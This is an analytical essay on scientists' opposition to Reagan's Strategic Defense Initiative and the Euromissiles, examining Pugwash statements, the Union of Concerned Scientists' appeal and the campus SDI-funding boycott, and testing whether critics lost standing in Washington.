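# Scientists' opposition to the Strategic Defense Initiative and their standing with the Reagan administration

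## The missile defence programme, the Euromissiles and the scientists involved

The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was an American research programme on defence against ballistic missiles. President Ronald Reagan set it in motion with a televised speech on 23 March 1983, and the press soon nicknamed it "Star Wars". Later that year the United States began stationing new nuclear missiles in Western Europe. Many American and European scientists publicly opposed one or both policies. They wrote technical critiques, testified, signed petitions and, on American campuses, pledged to refuse SDI money.

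According to a common account, scientists lost their standing in Washington by opposing the Strategic Defense Initiative, while Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader from 1985, listened to Soviet physicists such as Yevgeny Velikhov. The account is also presented as a lesson for AI scientists who oppose their own government's policy today. It combines several claims about different people, and testing them requires some knowledge of the weapons, organisations and officials involved.

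### Deterrence and Reagan's proposal

By the early 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack, a condition strategists called mutual assured destruction. Beth Fischer explains in *Nuclear Abolitionism, the Strategic Defense Initiative, and the 1987 Intermediate Nuclear Forces Treaty* that because neither country had defences, the prospect of a devastating reply was thought to deter both from striking first.

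A shield upsets this arrangement because it is worth most to the side that fires first. Suppose one country could stop most incoming missiles but not all. Many would still get through in a full attack, but if the country launched a surprise attack, its shield might work fairly well against the few missiles its enemy had left. In a crisis, both sides would know this. Roger Harrison, an American diplomat in London at the time, told ADST, an archive of diplomats' recollections, that the working assumption was that defensive measures "were really offensive in effect".

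Reagan found the whole doctrine repugnant. In *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative* (1983), he asked whether it would not be "better to save lives than to avenge them", and called on the scientists "who gave us nuclear weapons" to find a way to make those weapons "impotent and obsolete". He conceded that the task might not be finished by the end of the century, and that defences paired with offensive weapons could look aggressive. Because he had asked scientists for help on television, those who came out against the programme were turning down a public request from the president.

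Reagan had consulted very few people. Fischer recounts that he kept his Secretary of State and Secretary of Defense out of the preparation for fear that the bureaucracy would kill the idea. George Shultz, the Secretary of State, learned of it two days before the speech. He and the National Security Advisor, Robert McFarlane, argued that the technology did not exist, that the cost would be exorbitant and that the allies would react badly. Outside scientists raised much the same objections. Shultz lost the argument, grudgingly came to support the programme and kept his post until the end of the presidency, so opposing SDI did not by itself ruin a person's standing with Reagan, though opposing it publicly may have.

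### What the programme became

Two study teams worked through 1983, and in January 1984 the Pentagon started a research programme based on the technical team's plan. A new office, the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO), ran it. The Pentagon's *Report to the Congress on the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1985), now available from the Reagan Library, describes research that would let "a future President and a future Congress" decide in the early 1990s whether to develop and deploy a defence. Most of the work was on non-nuclear weapons, such as lasers, particle beams and homing projectiles, and on the sensors and computers to direct them.

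SDIO put SDI's cost at about $26 billion for fiscal years 1985 to 1989. The Departments of Defense and Energy had already planned to request $15 to 18 billion for related research in those years, so the new money was about $8 to 11 billion. The Congressional Budget Office's *Analysis of the Costs of the Administration's Strategic Defense Initiative 1985-1989* (1984) gave nearly the same total but spread it over six years. Using press figures for the later years, it projected that SDI would grow from about 4 per cent of the Pentagon's research budget in 1984 to about 16 per cent in 1989.

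The programme's goals are harder to establish. In March 1984 Caspar Weinberger, the Secretary of Defense, spoke of a "thoroughly reliable and effective defense" against both ballistic and cruise missiles, though the Budget Office noted that SDI's budget left out air defence. A year later SDIO listed more modest aims, such as a better basis for deterrence, but still included eliminating the ballistic missile threat. The Office of Technology Assessment, an agency that advised Congress, concluded in *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies* (1985) that a shield able to protect the population against a determined Soviet effort did not appear to be a goal of the programme. Critics and supporters could therefore argue about different goals. A physicist who showed that no defence could save American cities had answered the president's speech, but a programme manager could reply, with some justice,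 that he had never promised such a defence.

### How a layered defence would work

A ballistic missile burns its engines for a few minutes and then coasts. Its upper stage, called the bus, releases several warheads on separate paths, along with decoys. SDIO divided the flight into four phases and planned to attack in each.

| Phase | Duration | What the defender faces |
|---|---|---|
| Boost | 150–300 seconds | A bright, hot rocket with all its warheads still on board |
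| Post-boost | 10–300 seconds | A bus that is releasing warheads and decoys |
| Midcourse | About 1,500 seconds | Warheads and decoys coasting together above the atmosphere |
| Terminal | 20–50 seconds | Warheads close to their targets, with the air filtering out light decoys |

The argument for several layers is that their leakage rates multiply. In the example that SDIO gave Congress, each of three independent layers lets through 10 per cent of the warheads that reach it, so 0.1 per cent, or ten out of 10,000, would arrive. If each layer let 30 per cent through, 2.7 per cent would arrive, or 270 warheads. The calculation also assumes that the layers fail independently, but a fault in shared sensors or software would weaken all of them at once.

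The defence depended most on the boost phase, the first minutes of flight before the missile releases its warheads. Destroying a missile then would spare the later layers 10 to 100 objects or more. A defence that began only at midcourse would face up to several hundred times as many targets, most of them decoys. SDIO therefore told Congress that coping with an unconstrained Soviet attack was "strongly dependent on the viability of a boost-phase intercept system".

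It was also the hardest part. In a mass launch the defence might have to destroy ten or more missiles a second. Soviet missiles rose from deep inside Soviet territory, below the horizon for any weapon on American soil, so the weapons, or at least mirrors to aim their beams, had to be in orbit. The Soviet Union could also build more missiles and decoys, harden its rockets or attack the orbiting stations. SDIO itself listed all of these as possible responses.

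### What the ABM Treaty forbade

Missile defence weapons in orbit conflicted with the 1972 American-Soviet Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. Under Article I, each country undertook not to build a defence of its whole territory. Article III allowed two sites, later reduced to one, with no more than 100 interceptors each. Article V mattered most for SDI. In the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, it commits each country not to "develop, test, or deploy" systems or components based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land platforms. The two governments also agreed to discuss limits on systems that used "other physical principles", a phrase that would cover lasers, if such systems appeared.

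The ABM Treaty still allowed laboratory research. SDIO relied on this, citing the chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, who had told the Senate in 1972 that research short of field-testing a prototype was allowed. SDI could therefore comply with the treaty for some years as a research programme. Deploying the orbiting defence it was meant to make possible would break the treaty unless Moscow agreed to an amendment or Washington withdrew with six months' notice.

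### The Euromissiles

The dispute over missiles in Europe began before the Strategic Defense Initiative. From 1976 the Soviet Union deployed the SS-20, a mobile missile with three accurate warheads that could reach Western Europe but not the United States. On 12 December 1979 NATO ministers offered the Soviet Union talks and announced that, if the talks failed, they would station 108 American Pershing II missiles and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles in Western Europe from 1983. The missiles on both sides are called "Euromissiles". In November 1981 Reagan proposed to cancel the American deployment if the Soviet Union gave up its own missiles, but the Soviet government refused.

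The dispute over the Euromissiles peaked in the autumn after the SDI speech. The Wilson Center's *Whither Pax Atomica?* cites the historian Lawrence Wittner's estimate that five million people around the world joined disarmament demonstrations in October 1983. On 22 November the West German parliament approved the deployment. The first missiles arrived the next day, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks in Geneva, which did not resume until March 1985.

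By then SDI had become part of the bargaining. Gorbachev offered deep cuts in missiles if Reagan would confine SDI to the laboratory, and Reagan refused, most famously at their meeting in Reykjavik in October 1986. On 28 February 1987 Gorbachev dropped the condition and offered a separate agreement on the European missiles. In December he and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, under which both countries scrapped all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres.

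### The scientists' organisations

Scientists took part in these disputes through five organisations. The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, founded in 1957, brought scientists from East and West together as individuals, mostly in private meetings. Pugwash was the only one of the five with an international membership.

Two American groups, the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) and the Federation of American Scientists, campaigned at home before Congress and the public. The UCS was founded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1969, and veterans of the wartime atomic bomb project set up the Federation in 1945. Members of the US National Academy of Sciences' Committee on International Security and Arms Control met Soviet counterparts in private and ran no campaign. The Committee of Soviet Scientists, founded in 1983 under Velikhov, worked with the approval of the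 Soviet leadership and spoke largely to foreign audiences.

The groups are easy to confuse because some people worked with more than one. Richard Garwin, a physicist at IBM and a prominent critic of SDI, took part in Pugwash, sat on the Academy's committee and wrote for UCS. His work for one group is not evidence about the others.

### The officials

Weinberger was the only one of Reagan's senior advisers who backed SDI enthusiastically. George Keyworth, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, was Reagan's science adviser until the end of 1985 and defended the programme before Congress. Donald Hicks oversaw the Pentagon's research and engineering from 1985. Lieutenant General James Abrahamson directed SDIO and reported directly to Weinberger. The scientists Gerold Yonas and James Ionson worked under Abrahamson, Yonas as SDIO's chief scientist and Ionson as head of its office for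 innovative science and technology. SDIO had reserved about 5 per cent of its budget for such work, and university physicists who wanted a share would apply to Ionson's office.

### Standing and partisan readings

There are several kinds of standing, and a scientist can lose one and keep the others. One kind is access, which means being heard. Garwin had access to Congress in 1985, when he and the Stanford physicist Sidney Drell, another well-known critic, sat on the advisory panel for the Office of Technology Assessment's study. That does not show whether he had access to the White House.

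Shultz could see Reagan whenever he needed to, and late in 1983 he gave him a paper defending mutual assured destruction. But he admitted, in a passage that Fischer quotes, that he made "little real impact on the president".

Eligibility covers money, security clearances and posts. A physicist would have lost eligibility if Ionson's office had rejected his grant application because of his politics. One who had signed the campus pledge not to seek or accept SDI money would have given up his eligibility for that money voluntarily, and it would be odd to count this as a punishment.

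A partisan reading is an official's judgement that a scientist speaks for a side, such as a political party. One official in the ADST interviews described opposition to arms control in space as general Republican policy. A colleague who saw it that way could easily have taken a physicist's plea for a ban on space weapons as Democratic politics.

Listeners may also associate an argument with the Soviet side. Moscow encouraged the Western peace movement, and the Wilson Center history notes that this made it easier for Western governments to dismiss peace groups as Soviet-sponsored. An American diplomat named Shostal told ADST about a lecture in Hamburg in which the Soviet physicist Roald Sagdeev argued that SDI would never work and that it was destabilising. Shostal was listening for Soviet motives, and the physics did not persuade him. He heard a contradiction, concluded that the Soviets had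 other worries they were not stating, and gave up his own early hostility to SDI. The two arguments are compatible, because generals have to prepare for a defence that might work even when physicists expect it to fail.

An official may also see a scientist as being on the side of a policy's opponents. A Pentagon manager who set aside a physicist's laser calculation because the physicist had signed a petition against SDI would be treating him as an opponent of the programme, without assuming that he sided with Moscow or the Democrats. Any of these views of a scientist can be correct, and an official can hold one and still trust the scientist's numbers, but whether officials did so has to be established from evidence.

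### The common account as separate claims

Taken apart, the account comes to seven claims, and some of them could be true while others are false.

1. The scientists' organisations, Pugwash included, campaigned publicly against SDI and the Euromissiles. Their own statements can settle this, one organisation at a time.
2. The opponents had standing with the Reagan administration to begin with. Signs that officials ignored them before March 1983 would count against it.
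3. They lost some of it afterwards. Support would have to come from a dated change in access, credence or eligibility, with a named part of the government.
4. Their public opposition caused the loss. It would help the claim if private critics with the same views kept their standing, and hurt it if scientists who stayed silent fared no better.
5. Soviet physicists had Gorbachev's ear and changed his decisions. Archives and memoirs bear on this. Even if it is true, a Soviet physicist who attacked SDI was agreeing with his own government, so his access is a poor measure of what dissent costs.
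6. The opposition achieved too little to be worth the price. Budgets, votes in Congress and treaties are the places to look.
7. AI scientists who oppose their government's policy now are in a similar enough position for the lesson to carry over. This depends on who needs whom: a government that can get the same expertise from companies or from more willing scientists gives up little by shutting its critics out.

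## What Pugwash said about the Euromissiles and SDI

Pugwash opposed both the Euromissiles and SDI, and it gave its statements to the press. It developed its positions in small private meetings of scientists, military officers and former ministers from both blocs, and it usually made demands of Moscow and Washington together. It organised no boycott, and its closest equivalent to a petition was a declaration endorsed by Nobel laureates, so the common account of a public campaign fits Pugwash only loosely. Pugwash could have lost standing through its statements only if someone in the Reagan administration had noticed them and held them against the scientists.

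### The Geneva workshops

Pugwash held its first workshop on nuclear forces in Europe on 19 and 20 January 1980, about five weeks after NATO decided to station American missiles there. Pugwash (1980) called the subject a "current crisis", and a year later Pugwash (1981) reported on another workshop under the same title. In July 1981, Pugwash (1981) covered the fourth workshop, on resuming arms negotiations. Pugwash (1982) reported on the fifth, and by June 1988, six months after the INF Treaty was signed, the series had reached its sixteenth workshop (Pugwash, 1988).

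The ninth workshop met on 11 and 12 December 1983, less than three weeks after the first American missiles arrived in West Germany. Forty people from 16 countries attended, according to the list in Pugwash (1984). The seven Americans included Garwin and Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense for most of the 1960s. The five Soviet participants included General Yuri Lebedev of the armed forces. Velikhov did not attend, and he is also not on the lists for December 1984 and June 1987.

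Afterwards Pugwash's ten-member Executive Committee wrote a public statement, took sole responsibility for it and warned readers not to treat it as a consensus of the participants. Two of the ten were Americans, the physicist Bernard Feld and John Holdren, an energy specialist at Berkeley who later became President Obama's science adviser. Two others belonged to the Soviet and Polish academies of sciences. Normally only this committee or the larger Pugwash Council could authorise a statement in Pugwash's name, so the December 1983 text cannot be attributed to Garwin just because he attended.

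Holdren wrote in the Pugwash newsletter (1985) that the workshops were meant to give early warning of trouble that new weapons might cause and to produce ideas on practical matters, such as how to count missiles or check compliance. But about half the time went to basic questions, whatever the agenda said. Some participants thought this a waste. Holdren disagreed because he believed arms control was failing for lack of agreement on principles, such as whether more and better nuclear weapons could bring any military advantage. The committee intended its statements to put those principles before governments and the public.

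Pugwash members had been discussing how public to be. At a 1981 symposium on the organisation's future, which Pugwash covered, the physicist and Pugwash co-founder Joseph Rotblat offered a paper called "Should Pugwash go Public?"

### The Warsaw declaration and the letters to Andropov and Reagan

In 1981 the Pugwash Council, meeting at Banff in Canada, urged a freeze of the American and Soviet arsenals (Pugwash, 1981). It went further at its next conference, in Warsaw in August 1982, with a declaration, "The Dangers of Nuclear War", that demanded a halt to the arms race and deep cuts in nuclear arsenals. Poland asked the Committee on Disarmament, the negotiating forum in Geneva, to circulate the text officially. Its request, *Letter Dated 8 September 1982 from the Permanent Representative* (Committee on Disarmament, 1982), gave the number of Nobel laureates behind the declaration as 97. By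 November 1983 Pugwash was citing 111, presumably because more had signed.

The laureates had signed demands that would have bound both superpowers, and there were too many signatories to dismiss as Soviet sympathisers. A suspicious official could still have objected to the setting, because Poland was under martial law and a Warsaw Pact government was distributing the declaration.

In the summer of 1983, a working group at the Pugwash conference in Venice warned against deploying the cruise missiles and Pershing IIs that were due in Europe at the end of the year. Clark (1983), in *Viewpoints*, interviewed the Toronto physicist Eric Fawcett on his return from the conference. On 9 November Martin Kaplan, the Secretary General of Pugwash, sent Reagan and the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, the same letter with the names changed, and told each that the other was getting one.

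Kaplan urged "a maximum effort by both sides" to reach agreement by December. If they failed, he wanted them to postpone further deployments and keep talking until they succeeded. In the text that Pugwash printed, he argued that nuclear weapons had no military use and that these deployments would leave both sides less secure. He enclosed the Executive Committee's June statement, which made the same request, and offered his and Feld's help.

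The same request would have affected the two sides unequally. NATO was weeks away from a deployment it had been preparing for four years, and postponing it would have meant giving up, at least for a time, the pressure Washington was relying on in the talks. The Soviet Union would have had to stop adding missiles but could have kept the SS-20s it already had. An American official could believe Kaplan was honest and still see that, under the letter's proposal, Washington would have had to give up more that month.

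The January 1984 newsletter carried Kaplan's letter but no reply from Reagan or Andropov. The letters were only about two months old, and Andropov was gravely ill, so the missing replies are weak evidence that Reagan snubbed the scientists, and they would count equally against Andropov. Whether either leader replied later is unknown.

Kaplan also asked the secretaries of the national Pugwash groups to raise the matter with their own governments, especially their foreign ministries. In October, the West German group had published a memorandum proposing steps for the West German government to take against Pershing IIs, cruise missiles and SS-20s. The Canadian group asked its prime minister to travel to Moscow and Washington to keep the talks going. The Dutch prime minister met several members of the Dutch group and discussed at length the deployments they opposed. The British and Italian groups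 were preparing similar approaches to their governments.

Kaplan's list in Pugwash includes no American or Soviet group. The Dutch meeting is the clearest case of access in the episode, and the people who got it opposed a policy of the alliance their government belonged to.

### The December 1983 statement, demand by demand

By the ninth workshop, the Soviet Union had announced counter-deployments, and the Executive Committee no longer thought negotiations could achieve much in the short term. It wanted each government to act on its own, without waiting for a treaty, and argued that this was safe because both had far more nuclear weapons than they needed to deter an attack.

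The committee did not work out what its proposals would cost. The rough estimates below are based on the forces and doctrines of the time.

| Demand | Cost to Washington and NATO | Cost to Moscow |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze all nuclear deployments in Europe, including the European Soviet Union | Stop after the first few of 572 planned missiles | Stop adding missiles and halt the counter-deployments, but keep the existing SS-20s |
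| Later, remove the new NATO missiles and the Soviet counter-deployments | Lose every Euromissile deployed so far | Lose only the weapons brought in as a reply |
| Keep nuclear weapons at least 100 km from the border between the alliances | Pull back forward weapons on which NATO's plans relied | Pull back battlefield weapons on which its plans relied less |
| Halt weapons that threaten the other side's ability to retaliate | Give up the Pershing II and other accurate new missiles | Give up comparable Soviet missiles |
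| Promise not to launch on warning, before any warhead has landed | Give up an option | Give up an option that Moscow had refused to rule out |
| Promise not to use nuclear weapons first | Abandon a central part of NATO's defence plans | Nothing new, because Moscow had already promised |
| In the longer term, clear nuclear weapons from the Atlantic to the Urals and reduce conventional forces | Withdraw American weapons; Britain and France disarm at home | Clear European Russia of nuclear weapons and cut its large tank armies |

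The main argument for calling the statement one-sided concerns its early steps. Jorma Miettinen, a Finnish radiochemist on the Pugwash Council, wrote in the same issue of Pugwash that NATO was to install 41 missiles in the first year, while the Soviet Union had about 1,000 intermediate-range warheads in Europe. A freeze would have preserved that difference. Removing NATO's missiles would then have met Moscow's main demand in the Geneva talks, that there be no American missiles at all.

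In return, the committee thought there was "reason to think" that earlier Soviet offers of large SS-20 reductions would still stand, but it did not give the reason. Andropov's latest offer, from October 1983, would have left the Soviet Union with 140 of these missiles, carrying 420 warheads, and the United States with none. The committee's early steps therefore led to an outcome close to the Soviet negotiating position, and the Soviet concession came last and depended on Moscow's goodwill.

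The praise for the Soviet promise not to use nuclear weapons first had a similar weakness. NATO threatened to use nuclear weapons first because it feared losing a conventional war. The Soviet Union had larger tank armies, so it gave up little by making the promise, which nobody could verify. Holdren's own account of the workshop describes a long discussion of how hard it is to separate declared intentions from capabilities. Yet the committee called the promise an important measure and urged NATO to make the same one.

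The wording could also have irritated an American reader. The committee placed NATO's deployments first and described the Soviet "counter-deployments" as following them, and it wrote of the "collapse" of talks that the Soviet delegation had left. It quoted its June statement, which blamed past and planned deployments on both sides, but never directly criticised the original build-up of SS-20s.

But the committee's proposals also conflicted with Soviet positions. The freeze would have required Moscow to halt its counter-deployments while the first American missiles were still in West Germany, although Moscow maintained that it could accept none. The committee rejected the pursuit of equal numbers in every class of weapon, which undercut the Soviet argument for matching the British and French missiles as much as the American argument for matching the SS-20s. The longer-term goals would have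 required the Soviet Union to give up a great deal, including every nuclear weapon west of the Urals.

Some of the discussion around the statement was critical of Moscow. Holdren reported that some participants thought the Reagan administration wanted its new weapons more than a treaty, while others suspected that the Soviets hoped to win through Western public opinion without conceding much. Miettinen called the Soviet build-up an error that had shaken West German faith in American protection. He also complained that many peace movements had campaigned only against NATO's missiles.

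Miettinen even proposed a compromise under which some American missiles would stay. The two governments had been deadlocked over whether to count British and French weapons, so he proposed counting them in part. He put the warheads on British and French submarines at 176 to 208 and suggested halving that figure, because the warheads were relatively inaccurate and fewer than 60 per cent of the submarines could be ready to fire at once. Adding 18 French land-based missiles gave 106 to 122. If the Soviet Union kept 420 warheads, the United States could then have 298 to 314. Miettinen offered the numbers only as an illustration, but a Pugwash Council member was clearly free to argue for an American deployment that the Executive Committee wanted removed.

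A fair-minded official could have called the early steps in the December 1983 statement one-sided. After 1987, he could also have argued that the INF Treaty eliminated all the SS-20s, while the committee's plan might have left many in place. The committee could have answered that in 1983 nobody could count on a Soviet leader like Gorbachev. The official would have found it much harder to show that the committee spoke for Moscow, since Moscow had rejected some of its requests. But an official who looked only at the results for NATO that winter might not have cared whether the committee spoke for Moscow or had only made a one-sided proposal.

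### Weapons in space and the ABM Treaty

The eleventh workshop met on 15 and 16 December 1984, a month after Reagan's re-election and shortly before Shultz was to meet the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko. In the statement that Pugwash printed, the Executive Committee firmly opposed space-based missile defence and the "weaponization of space" in general, though it did not mention Reagan or SDI by name.

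The committee was convinced that, for decades at least, no defence could protect whole societies from nuclear attack. It also believed that trying to build one would destroy the ABM Treaty and other arms agreements. Shostal had found these two points contradictory in Hamburg, but the committee connected them. It argued that a government facing even a partly effective defence would build more missiles as insurance, so a shield could speed up the arms race without ever protecting a city.

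The committee asked both governments to ban further development and deployment of anti-satellite weapons, recommit themselves to the ABM Treaty and stop testing nuclear explosives. It included anti-satellite weapons because their technology was so close to that of space-based missile defence that, in its view, neither could be stopped alone. It also asked both sides to stop deploying nuclear weapons while they negotiated reductions, and to stop flight tests that made missiles more accurate. Most of these steps could begin at once, before any treaty, if each side matched the other.

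By now Pugwash was reaching an American audience. Holdren reported unusually high attendance at the committee's press conference on 17 December and interviews with participants on American radio and television. The workshops remained private.

Pugwash gave a full day of the fifteenth workshop, in June 1987, to the ABM Treaty and SDI (Pugwash 1987). In a more technical statement than before, the Executive Committee argued that no technology, new or old, offered a prospect of protecting populations against an enemy who could freely change his forces in response. Some supporters of SDI had retreated to the easier goal of protecting missile silos. The committee doubted that even this would work against an unrestricted attack. If it did, it would only make retaliation more certain, and so leave the two countries in the mutual assured destruction that Reagan had wanted to escape.

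The committee criticized Washington much more harshly than it had in 1983. The Reagan administration had adopted a "broad interpretation" of the ABM Treaty, under which it could develop and test space-based defences that used new technologies. The committee said that Article V explicitly ruled this out, called the supposed ambiguity "phony" and warned that persisting would do "irreparable damage" to American credibility in future agreements.

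The committee found real ambiguities elsewhere in the treaty, for instance over early-warning radars, and wanted the two governments to settle most of them in the treaty's joint commission. Washington had for years accused Moscow of breaking the treaty with a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. A US official could fairly have complained that the committee spent a paragraph condemning the American reading of the treaty but did not mention this radar. The committee also welcomed recent Warsaw Pact communiqués about making conventional forces more defensive.

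The reading list leaned the same way. Pugwash listed three articles by Lord Zuckerman, a former British chief scientific adviser, among the background documents, one of them titled "Reagan's Highest Folly". The list also included the administration's case, in a speech by Paul Nitze, its senior arms control adviser, who argued that the treaty prohibited only the deployment of SDI.

On the Euromissiles, however, the committee now agreed with Reagan. It hoped that both governments would accept the "double-zero option", which extended his 1981 proposal to some shorter-range missiles. It then wanted to cut intercontinental forces by at least 10 per cent a year, which by its own figure would halve them in about seven years (assuming each cut is a tenth of what remains). It thought the arsenals could eventually fall to a tenth of their 1987 size or less without either side losing confidence that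 it could retaliate. At Reykjavik, Reagan had also committed himself to deep reductions, but he believed they were compatible with SDI, and the committee disagreed.

A month later, 12 people signed a separate text for Pugwash's thirtieth anniversary. They listed causes on which Pugwash had concentrated its efforts, including support for "the widespread movements among scientists" against SDI. This is the closest that Pugwash came to claiming a part in campaigns like those of the Union of Concerned Scientists. The signatories did not describe this support.

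The same issue of Pugwash reported that Dorothy Hodgkin, the British chemist who was president of Pugwash, had received the Lenin Peace Prize in Moscow, partly for her work in that role. Kaplan wrote that the money from this and two Western prizes would go to the Pugwash Foundation. An official looking for Soviet ties could have pointed to a Soviet state prize helping to pay for Pugwash's future work. But this was in the summer of 1987, too late to explain any loss of standing in the years when Washington argued most fiercely about the Euromissiles and launched SDI.

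In September 1988 the Pugwash Council issued a declaration from Dagomys, in the Soviet Union, urging scientists to address environmental destruction and global poverty as well as arms reduction (Pugwash 1988).

### Attacks on Pugwash and the officials' silence

People accused Pugwash of serving the Soviet side, but the known accusers were outside the government. Kaplan complained in Pugwash that followers of Lyndon LaRouche, the leader of a fringe political movement in the United States, had put up posters around Venice and talked their way into press conferences. He added that *Executive Intelligence Review*, an expensive LaRouche magazine for business readers, was spreading false rumours about Pugwash by telephone and in print, and that such groups had already vilified some participants. He did not repeat the accusations, so his account is evidence of a hostile campaign but not of exactly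 what it alleged.

Phyllis Schlafly, a conservative activist with a much larger following, had attacked Pugwash early in Reagan's presidency. She portrayed it as a source of disarmament propaganda that asked only the United States to reduce its weapons, and she blamed Pugwash participants who had joined the Kennedy administration for American military decline. Her attack thus associated Pugwash with both the Soviet Union and past Democratic governments. A Reagan supporter could have encountered these associations without reading a Pugwash newsletter. She was wrong that Pugwash wanted only American reductions, since the Council's 1981 appeal for a freeze covered both arsenals and Kaplan later wrote to both leaders.

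No Reagan official is known to have called Pugwash partisan or pro-Soviet. For now, the common account that Pugwash lost its standing in Washington because officials saw it as taking sides is a conjecture. Supporting it would require such a statement, or an act that shows the same judgement, such as an official forbidding his staff to attend Pugwash meetings. That evidence may yet turn up in a private memorandum, but a harsh remark about SDI's American critics would not confirm the account.

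It is also unclear how much standing Pugwash had with the Reagan administration. The participant lists for December 1983, December 1984 and June 1987 include former American officials and retired officers, but nobody from the White House, the State Department or SDIO. Kaplan did not seem to expect to be heard. He wrote in a review of a book on crisis prevention for the January 1984 issue that the administration's "hawks" should read it "but probably won't".

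According to the list in Pugwash, NATO staff still attended the workshop of December 1984, including Lieutenant General T. Huitfeldt, the director of the alliance's International Military Staff, and a US Navy captain who worked there. They came as individuals, and their presence is little evidence of opinion in the White House. But it shows that a serving American officer could still attend a year after the Executive Committee had asked NATO to remove its new missiles.

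## American petitions, the campus boycott and surveys of scientists

The public campaigns usually cited were American, and Pugwash ran none of them. Between May 1985 and June 1986, scientists who opposed SDI bought a newspaper advertisement, organised a boycott on university campuses and wrote an open letter to Congress. Some prominent people, including the Princeton physicist and Nobel laureate Philip Anderson, joined all three, so adding up the numbers of participants would count them more than once.

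| Campaign | Who signed | What they asked or promised | Signers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCS appeal, May 1985 | Scientists, most of them members of the National Academy of Sciences | Asked both superpowers to negotiate a ban on weapons in space | About 1,000 |
| Pledge of non-participation, from mid-1985 | University faculty, researchers and graduate students | Promised neither to seek nor to accept SDI money | 6,500 by May 1986, later nearly 7,000 |
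| Open Letter to Congress, June 1986 | Present and former staff of industrial and government laboratories | Asked Congress to limit SDI to exploratory research | 2,100 by mid-1987 |

Only the pledge required scientists to give anything up.

### The Union of Concerned Scientists' appeal

UCS opened its campaign on 30 May 1985 with a full-page advertisement in *The New York Times* and a television spot in the Washington area. In the spot, a small boy with a teddy bear recited "Twinkle, twinkle, little star" at his bedroom window until an explosion filled the screen with light. According to Physics Today's *Star Wars and the debate among physicists*, UCS spent $90,000 on the campaign and had signed up about 1,000 scientists, including 700 members of the National Academy of Sciences and 54 Nobel laureates.

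In the advertisement, UCS called SDI technologically naive, militarily foolhardy, economically ruinous and morally repugnant. Physicists had special authority only on the first charge. Even on that charge, UCS criticized an "impenetrable shield", which SDIO denied it was trying to build, although the president had promised something close to it.

The appeal the scientists actually signed was milder. The Los Angeles Times' *700 Scientists Call for End to Research on 'Star Wars'* reported that they urged both superpowers to "negotiate a total ban on the testing and deployment of weapons in space" and to suspend anti-satellite tests in the meantime. Like Pugwash's requests over the Euromissiles, this one treated the two governments alike but would have affected them unequally. Physics Today noted that the Soviet Union had already tested anti-satellite weapons, while the United States was developing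 a more versatile one. The Air Force first fired it at a satellite that September, in a test that a moratorium in May would have prevented.

Arno Penzias of Bell Labs refused to sign the UCS statement, although his colleague Robert Wilson, with whom he had shared a Nobel Prize, did sign. Penzias called it "more polemic than science" and thought it dishonest to use his credentials to judge a programme he had not studied. This was a fair criticism of any signer whose field was remote from missile defence, and with 700 Academy members on the list there must have been many.

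Penzias also thought scientists should wait for the data before taking sides, but this argument was weaker. Henry Kendall, the MIT physicist who chaired UCS, argued that a determined enemy could penetrate any shield. No laboratory result would have settled that, because the Soviet Union could respond to a better laser with more missiles or decoys. Congress also had to vote on the funding every year, long before the data came in. But UCS overreached when it announced that there was "not a shred of scientific evidence" that SDI would work, since the purpose of a research programme is to find out. UCS had also already had to correct some of its own technical estimates, which made its certainty awkward.

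The argument grew more hostile on both sides. At the UCS press conference, three people who later admitted that they were not journalists heckled Garwin, and one sneered that he had never served in the military. Gerold Yonas, SDIO's chief scientist, had received the same treatment from opponents of SDI, and he complained that the debate was "turning nasty and divisive".

### Why the boycotters refused the money

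In March 1985 SDIO's James Ionson met university researchers to interest them in his programme. He told them that academic participation would bring SDI "prestige and credibility" and would "influence the Congress to be more generous in funding the program".

In early June, Paul Gray, the president of MIT, accused SDIO of trying to use MIT and other universities as "political instruments" and declared, "This university will not be so used." But Gray did not forbid his faculty to take SDI money. His provost, Francis Low, had explained a few days earlier that professors could work on any suitable project as long as the contract did not restrict publication or access. Low added that accepting SDI contracts did not commit MIT to any position on the programme.

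Some physicists doubted that a disclaimer would be enough. Vera Kistiakowsky of MIT, in a talk printed by the Forum on Physics and Society (1986), pointed out that a university has to sign the contract, house the work and collect the overhead. If many professors took part, she argued, SDI's backers would inevitably present this to Congress as strong university support. David Mermin of Cornell went further in Physics Today, arguing that every application for money would convey an "implicit scientific endorsement" to Congress, whatever the applicant thought of SDI. On this view, a scientist who did not want to endorse SDI had to refuse its money, and do so publicly for Congress to notice.

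Kistiakowsky's other worries about the universities would have applied even if the shield had been feasible. SDIO said it would normally leave campus research unclassified, but reserved the right to classify some of it. She also feared that a large, fast-growing programme in a few militarily useful areas would pull students into those areas while other basic research was shrinking.

The boycott began among junior scientists. At Cornell, postdoctoral researcher David Wright and graduate student Lisbeth Gronlund started campaigning against SDI grants in May 1985 and took a petition to the faculty in mid-June. Physics professors John Kogut and Michael Weissman began a similar drive at the University of Illinois. In the abridged text published by the American Physical Society, signers called SDI "ill conceived and dangerous" and promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds". They encouraged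 others to join them and hoped to persuade the public and Congress not to support the programme.

In a reply to critics that Physics Today printed in April 1986, Weissman and Kogut explained that only some campuses, not including Illinois, used the pledge's paragraphs about lending a university's name to SDI. A physicist at Illinois could therefore sign the pledge without having any view on Ionson's remarks about prestige. Weissman and Kogut considered those paragraphs less important than the dangers of the programme and the refusal itself.

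### How many signed the pledge

The pledge spread quickly in the autumn of 1985. In October, The Harvard Crimson's *A Commendable Stand* (1985) reported that it had reached more than 40 campuses and that majorities of the physics faculty had signed at 12 of them. One third of Harvard's physicists had signed. At Princeton, 42 of 56 faculty and senior researchers in physics and 25 of 42 in mathematics had signed, according to a Reuters report in The Press, *Scientists vow to spurn 'star wars'* (1985). At Illinois, 53 of 73 physicists had signed by the end of September.

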